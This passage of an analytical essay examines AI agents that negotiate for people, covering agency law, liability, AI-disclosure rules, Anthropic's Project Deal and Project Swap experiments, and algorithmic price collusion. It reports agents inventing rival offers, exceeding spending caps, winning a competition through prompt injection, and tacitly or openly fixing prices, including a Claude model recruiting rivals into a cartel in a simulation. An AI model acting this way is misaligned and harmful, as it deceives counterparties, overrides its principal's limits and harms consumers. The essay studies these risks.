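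This doesn't make the contracts invalid. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. In Europe, according to Rida, AI has no legal personality, and the software is a technical means of expressing somebody's will. A company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. When an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

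Scholars disagree about how far the law should go beyond this, and Desai and Riedl (2025) describe several positions in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Jonathan Zittrain has urged society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that as software became more independent, the law would eventually have to treat it as a legal person. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin regard AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They would have the law ascribe intentions to these programs and hold people responsible for their use.

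Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent. Legal personhood could let companies avoid liability by blaming their programs, as Air Canada tried to do. They use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms to prevent. Developers would prevent some of these harms through ordinary software engineering, especially APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests. A shop's API, for example, can reject an order that exceeds a spending limit. Developers would also train models to respect duties such as loyalty.

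In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) also starts from the duties of human agents and warns that AI agents can deceive and manipulate their users. But Kolt doubts that the law's usual ways of controlling agents have simple equivalents for software, and proposes visibility, inclusivity and liability instead. Desai and Riedl reply that Kolt overlooks what engineers can already do.

Their reply is strongest for spending limits. An interface can compare a price with a cap, but it can't easily detect whether a sentence reveals a principal's priorities or whether a rival offer exists. Those cases would depend more on training, and in Liu's tests 48% of models' agreements breached at least one duty to the principal. Penalties don't solve this, because software can't pay damages or fear losing its job.

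Whether a program counts as a tool or an agent matters most when it exceeds its instructions. Suppose the buyer tells its software to pay at most 70 and the software agrees to 95. If the software is a tool, the buyer may have to bear the consequences, as with any other machine that malfunctions. If agency rules apply by analogy, the buyer owes the money only if the seller could reasonably believe that the software had authority to pay 95. A seller that had seen a signed cap of 70 could not reasonably believe that. Rida takes the second approach under European law, and adds that the buyer may then have a claim against the software's provider. A human agent would have to cover the overspending personally.

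### Whose lie it is

Fraud requires someone to know that a statement is false. Suppose the buyer tells its AI agent only to get a good price, and the agent invents the offer at 65. The buyer didn't know about the lie, the developer didn't know about the negotiation, and the law doesn't recognise a program as having a mind.

One answer is to look at what the programmer knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that both sides' software had made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. The exchange had cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake that the side that profited knew about. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer of that side's software had known or believed from when he wrote it until the trades took place. They found that he hadn't known of any mistake and that the exchange had no right to cancel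 the trades.

That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules better than a language model, whose developer can't foresee each sentence it will write. Ayres and Balkin's proposal would avoid having to prove actual intent by presuming that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. A developer or user who knew that an agent often invented rival offers would then find it hard to plead ignorance.

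The seller may not need to prove fraud. In *Moffatt*, the airline was liable for negligence because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Under American contract law, a party can often cancel a contract that it made because of a material misrepresentation, even an innocent one. The camera seller could ask for the camera back, whoever was to blame for the false offer. But few sellers would go to court over a used camera, or even learn that the offer never existed.

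### Saying that one is an AI

An agent may also have to disclose that it is an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's separate obligations for high-risk systems.

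California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the message's content and encourage a purchase or sale, or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses clearly and conspicuously that the account is a bot avoids liability. A seller who doesn't disclose this isn't necessarily breaking the law, because it also requires an intent to deceive.

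Article 50 protects people, so it doesn't require one AI agent to identify itself to another. An agent can also disclose that it is an AI without disclosing whom it represents. Online platforms may want to know both. According to Rida, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had improperly entered customer accounts and passed off automated browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputes the claims.

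A seller might want to hide its use of AI because disclosing it can reduce sales. Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019 on a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as proficient human workers. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. People have since become much more used to talking to AI. The callers also followed a tightly structured sales script and didn't haggle, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would demand a better price from a machine.

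### Norms for AI negotiators

Developers also set their own rules. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. This is close to what agency law requires of human agents, but a company document gives neither party a right to sue if the model fails to follow it.

Anthropic may be planning more detailed rules. According to press accounts of the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026), the company has been asking law firms how lawyers represent clients while respecting fair outcomes. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic calls the rules it is examining "negotiating norms". They cover signed instructions, when an agent should consult its user, and how it should judge another AI's reliability without growing ever more suspicious. These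 accounts rely on unnamed sources. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares the signed instructions to a mandate under the French Civil Code, which limits the holder to the powers it grants, but notes that an AI agent isn't a person.

Lawyers offer only a partial model for fair outcomes, because a lawyer mustn't lie to the other side but has no general duty to leave it a fair share of the surplus. Anthropic tested a more generous approach in an experiment published in September 2026, in which agents traded books for 201 employees. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The others also had to try to get everyone a book, and Clubic reports that they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ruthless agents did only 0.02 better for their principals.

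A human agent owes the principal loyalty, and would need the principal's consent to make even a small sacrifice, such as accepting a worse book so that a stranger could have one. An employee who joins an experiment on these terms may be happy to consent, but a customer who has asked for the best available deal has not agreed to accept a worse one for the other side's benefit. A developer that designs its agents to make such sacrifices would have to tell the customer.

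Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with licensed professionals. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A principal could learn from a certificate how an agent usually behaves, but not whether it had kept a particular secret or told the truth in a particular sale.

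## How the gains are divided and what outsiders lose

The joint surplus of a deal and each party's share of it exclude the deal's effects on anyone else. If two camera shops agree to stop discounting, their joint surplus rises because their customers pay more. A device that helps agents reach agreement can therefore benefit both parties and harm everyone else, or the reverse.

### Sixty-nine people and their belongings

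Project Deal gives some evidence on how AI agents divide the gains from real sales. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee had a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals over the company's chat system.

The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

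Comparing the same items across runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

If the buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, these estimates almost cancel out, and the price rises by 23 cents. Each side has a reason to pay for the stronger model, but if both do, the vendor collects two fees and neither side gets a much better price.

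Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents, a large difference given that the average person took part in between five and six. The stronger model may have found worthwhile trades that the weaker one missed, which would raise the joint surplus, or it may have got to the best items first, at the expense of other people in the same market. The estimate cannot distinguish between these explanations. Items offered by Opus agents were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference was not statistically significant.

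One of the published comparisons overstates how much a weaker buyer's agent raises the price. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. These averages cover different items, and the estimate that accounts for this is less than half as large. Even that estimate may be slightly too high, because people were randomly assigned models but the agents chose which deals to pursue.

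The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a standard test to rule out chance, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. A difference of a few dollars in the price of a used plush toy is also easy to overlook. The result is still worrying, because principals see only the deals their own agents made, not the ones better agents would have made.

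Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the effect shrank to about a dollar, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. But participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for toughness may have differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

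### A book for everyone

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), controlled the agents' instructions. In it, 201 employees across six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. The researchers then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

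Clubic reports that the "ruthless" agents did only 0.02 points better for their principals than the cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus did 0.12 points better than those running on Haiku. The choice of model mattered six times as much as the choice between these two sets of instructions. If cooperating lowered each principal's result by only 0.02 points, it would have raised the group's total as long as the other traders gained more than that from it.

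The score, however, was based on Claude's ranking of the books, not the reader's own. Anthropic had participants rank ten books themselves and found that the agent's order matched theirs on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but random guessing would match 50%. If the same rate held for the books that changed hands, 39 of every 100 swaps that looked like improvements to the agent would have left the reader with a book they liked less. A stronger model that gets higher-ranked books under a ranking like this one therefore gains less for its principal than the score suggests.

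Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, and that the agents traded well on what they knew. Much of the information an agent needs therefore has to come from its principal. The principal can share a great deal without revealing anything to the counterpart, provided the agent keeps it confidential.

### What friendly markets leave out

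The random assignment in these experiments makes it fairly clear that the choice of model caused some people to do better, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be elsewhere. The participants were colleagues trading things they were happy to part with, and one told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice". All the agents came from the same developer, and nobody had a business interest in tricking them. Anthropic says it didn't make the first market especially competitive, and warns that companies could optimise their offers to attract agents' attention or use prompt injection.

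Instructions may matter more when the counterpart is hostile. In the MIT competition, every agent ran on the same model, so only the prompts could explain why some agents did better than others, and the agent that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents performed.

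An agent that gets a worse price can still be worth using. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, describe users as trading off the quality of a decision against the effort they save. Someone who would never have advertised an old bike gains from selling it for $38, even if a better agent would have got $65. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

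Access to the better agents already depends on money. According to Clubic, OpenAI reserves its personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra for certain paying subscribers. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the analysis of the MIT competition, sees agents as an opportunity for people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator, but warns that the gap in bargaining power could widen if wealthy people get the best agents first.

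### Two producers and their customers

So far the gains and losses have stayed within the market, but they don't when the parties are sellers who compete for the same customers. Suppose two firms make an identical product at no cost, and the price in dollars is 12 minus their total output. If a firm expects its rival to produce *y* units, producing *x* units earns it *x*(12 − *x* − *y*), which is highest when *x* is (12 − *y*)/2. When both firms choose at the same time, each firm's output must be the best response to the other's, so each produces 4 units. The price is $4 and each firm earns $16.

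If one firm commits first to producing *x* units, it knows the follower will produce (12 − *x*)/2, which leaves a price of (12 − *x*)/2 as well. The leader therefore earns *x*(12 − *x*)/2, and it earns the most by producing 6 units. The follower then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

The customers' gain is the consumer surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. The first unit is worth almost 12 dollars to some customer, and each further unit is worth a little less, down to the market price for the last one. On a graph this gain is a triangle with an area of half the square of total output.

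| | Outputs | Price | Profits | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms agree to restrict output | 3, 3 | 6 | 18, 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Firms choose at the same time | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 | 32 | 32 |
| One firm leads | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 | 27 | 40.5 |
| Both commit to the leader's output | 6, 6 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 72 |

Compared with simultaneous choice, the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7, so the commitment reduces the firms' joint surplus by 5. But customers gain 8.50, so total surplus rises from 64 to 67.50.

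The last row is the firms' version of two clashing demands for 80. Both firms commit to leading and neither gives way, so they earn nothing and their customers get the product for free. In the auctions that Erdogan and colleagues ran, by contrast, nobody gained what the traders lost when exact information led agents to miss trades.

The first row is the best deal for the firms and the worst for their customers. The deal is hard to sustain, because a firm that produces 4 units while its rival keeps to 3 earns 20 instead of 18, and the rival earns 15. If both cheat, each earns 16. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the firms could solve it with a version of CliqueBot that produces 3 units when it meets its own copy and 4 otherwise. Cartel agreements are normally unenforceable under antitrust law, so cartels have had to police themselves, and programs that read each other's code could do that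 policing for them.

### Announcing a price rise

Sellers may not need anything as elaborate as matching programs. In the earlier price game, two firms that set prices at the same time both charged $4 and earned $16. They would earn $32 if both charged $8, but a firm that raises its price to $8 alone sells nothing until the other follows.

Suppose instead that the firm publicly announces that its price will rise to 8 next month. If the rival announces the same increase, both raise their prices. If the rival stays silent, the firm withdraws its announcement before losing any sales.

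By Farrell and Rabin's standards, such an announcement should not be believed in a single round. A firm whose announcement is believed would rather undercut, since charging 6 while its rival charges 8 earns it 36. It also wants the rival to charge 8 whatever it plans to charge itself. Repetition can make the announcement credible, because a firm that cheats gains 4 once and may then lose 16 in every later round if the price falls back to 4. Cheating is less profitable the faster the rival can detect a price cut, and software can check a competitor's price every few minutes.

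These announcements are difficult for competition law because customers can also use advance notice to plan purchases. EU law prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but firms may observe their rivals and adapt to them. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the Court of Justice held that producers' price announcements to customers did not in themselves reduce each producer's uncertainty about what its competitors would do.

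The European Commission examined such announcements in its container-shipping decision of July 2016. Fourteen shipping lines had regularly published their intended rate increases, typically three to five weeks ahead. Each announcement gave the size of the increase, the route and the starting date, but it did not state the full price a customer would pay or fully bind the line that made it. The Commission was concerned that the lines could use the announcements to test each other's intentions without much risk of losing customers.

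The lines offered to stop announcing only the size of a price increase. Any price they published would include the main components of the total bill and appear no more than 31 days before it took effect. They could then charge less than that price but not more. The Commission made these commitments binding for three years without finding that anyone had broken the law.

In effect, the Commission turned an announcement into a commitment that favours only customers, since a line can charge less than its published price but not more. The maximum by itself does little to prevent signalling, because a line can still publish a high price and discount it if no other line follows. The time limit and the requirement for fuller prices matter more, because they leave the lines less time to respond to one another and make the notice more useful to customers booking shipments.

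In 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines, alleging that they had used the start and end dates of fares in a shared computer database to propose fare increases to each other and negotiate over them. The airlines settled.

A firm can't escape these rules by letting software set its prices. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee working under the firm's direction. Clubic reports that in July 2026 the French competition authority relayed several companies' fears that AI agents could collude if they come to negotiate prices with one another. The law is harder to apply when two agents never exchange a message but still arrive at high prices.

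### Pricing agents that never speak

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs started with no information about the market, set prices repeatedly, and adjusted them based on the profits they earned. They ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so a shop using such a program could lose money for a long time first.

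Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself to read in later rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they couldn't talk to each other.

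With a production cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. Charging the cartel price instead of the competitive one raises each seller's profit by half and cuts consumer surplus by more than half. For every dollar the sellers gain, buyers lose about $1.70.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that asked agents for high long-run profit, and the agents settled above the competitive price under both. One prompt added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and the other added an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Prices were higher under the second prompt. Many owners might write either sentence without thinking about competition law. In their notes, the agents often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war.

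High prices alone don't prove collusion. At the cartel price, a seller could earn about 22% more in a round by cutting its price to 1.66, and an agent that never tries this may just be bad at setting prices. The agents' notes about price wars and their responses to each other's prices make that explanation less likely, but a written plan is imperfect evidence of why a model acts as it does. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes raised a related objection to the earlier work with learning programs. They found that prices depended heavily on how the programs learned, and were close to competitive when the programs also considered what other prices would have earned.

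The simulated markets are also unusually favourable to coordination because they have two identical sellers, steady demand and no newcomers, and both sellers use the same model with similar prompts. Jussi Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when language-model sellers differed in patience or in the data they had. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors may be better at both spotting a profitable price cut and foreseeing the retaliation. Outside the laboratory, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations with one nearby competitor rose when both stations appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. They had to infer which stations used the software from the pattern of price changes, and that software predates language models.

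When sellers can talk to each other, there is less doubt about what they are doing. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly, and that the tendency varied by model. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses in which Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its competitors into a price-fixing scheme. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the episode shows what a capable agent may do under careless instructions, but doesn't establish how often it would fix prices under ordinary ones.

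Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It warns that quirks harmless in a single agent may compound when many agents interact. A principal who asked for higher profits and checks only its own agent's results would have little reason to complain about a cartel that delivers them.
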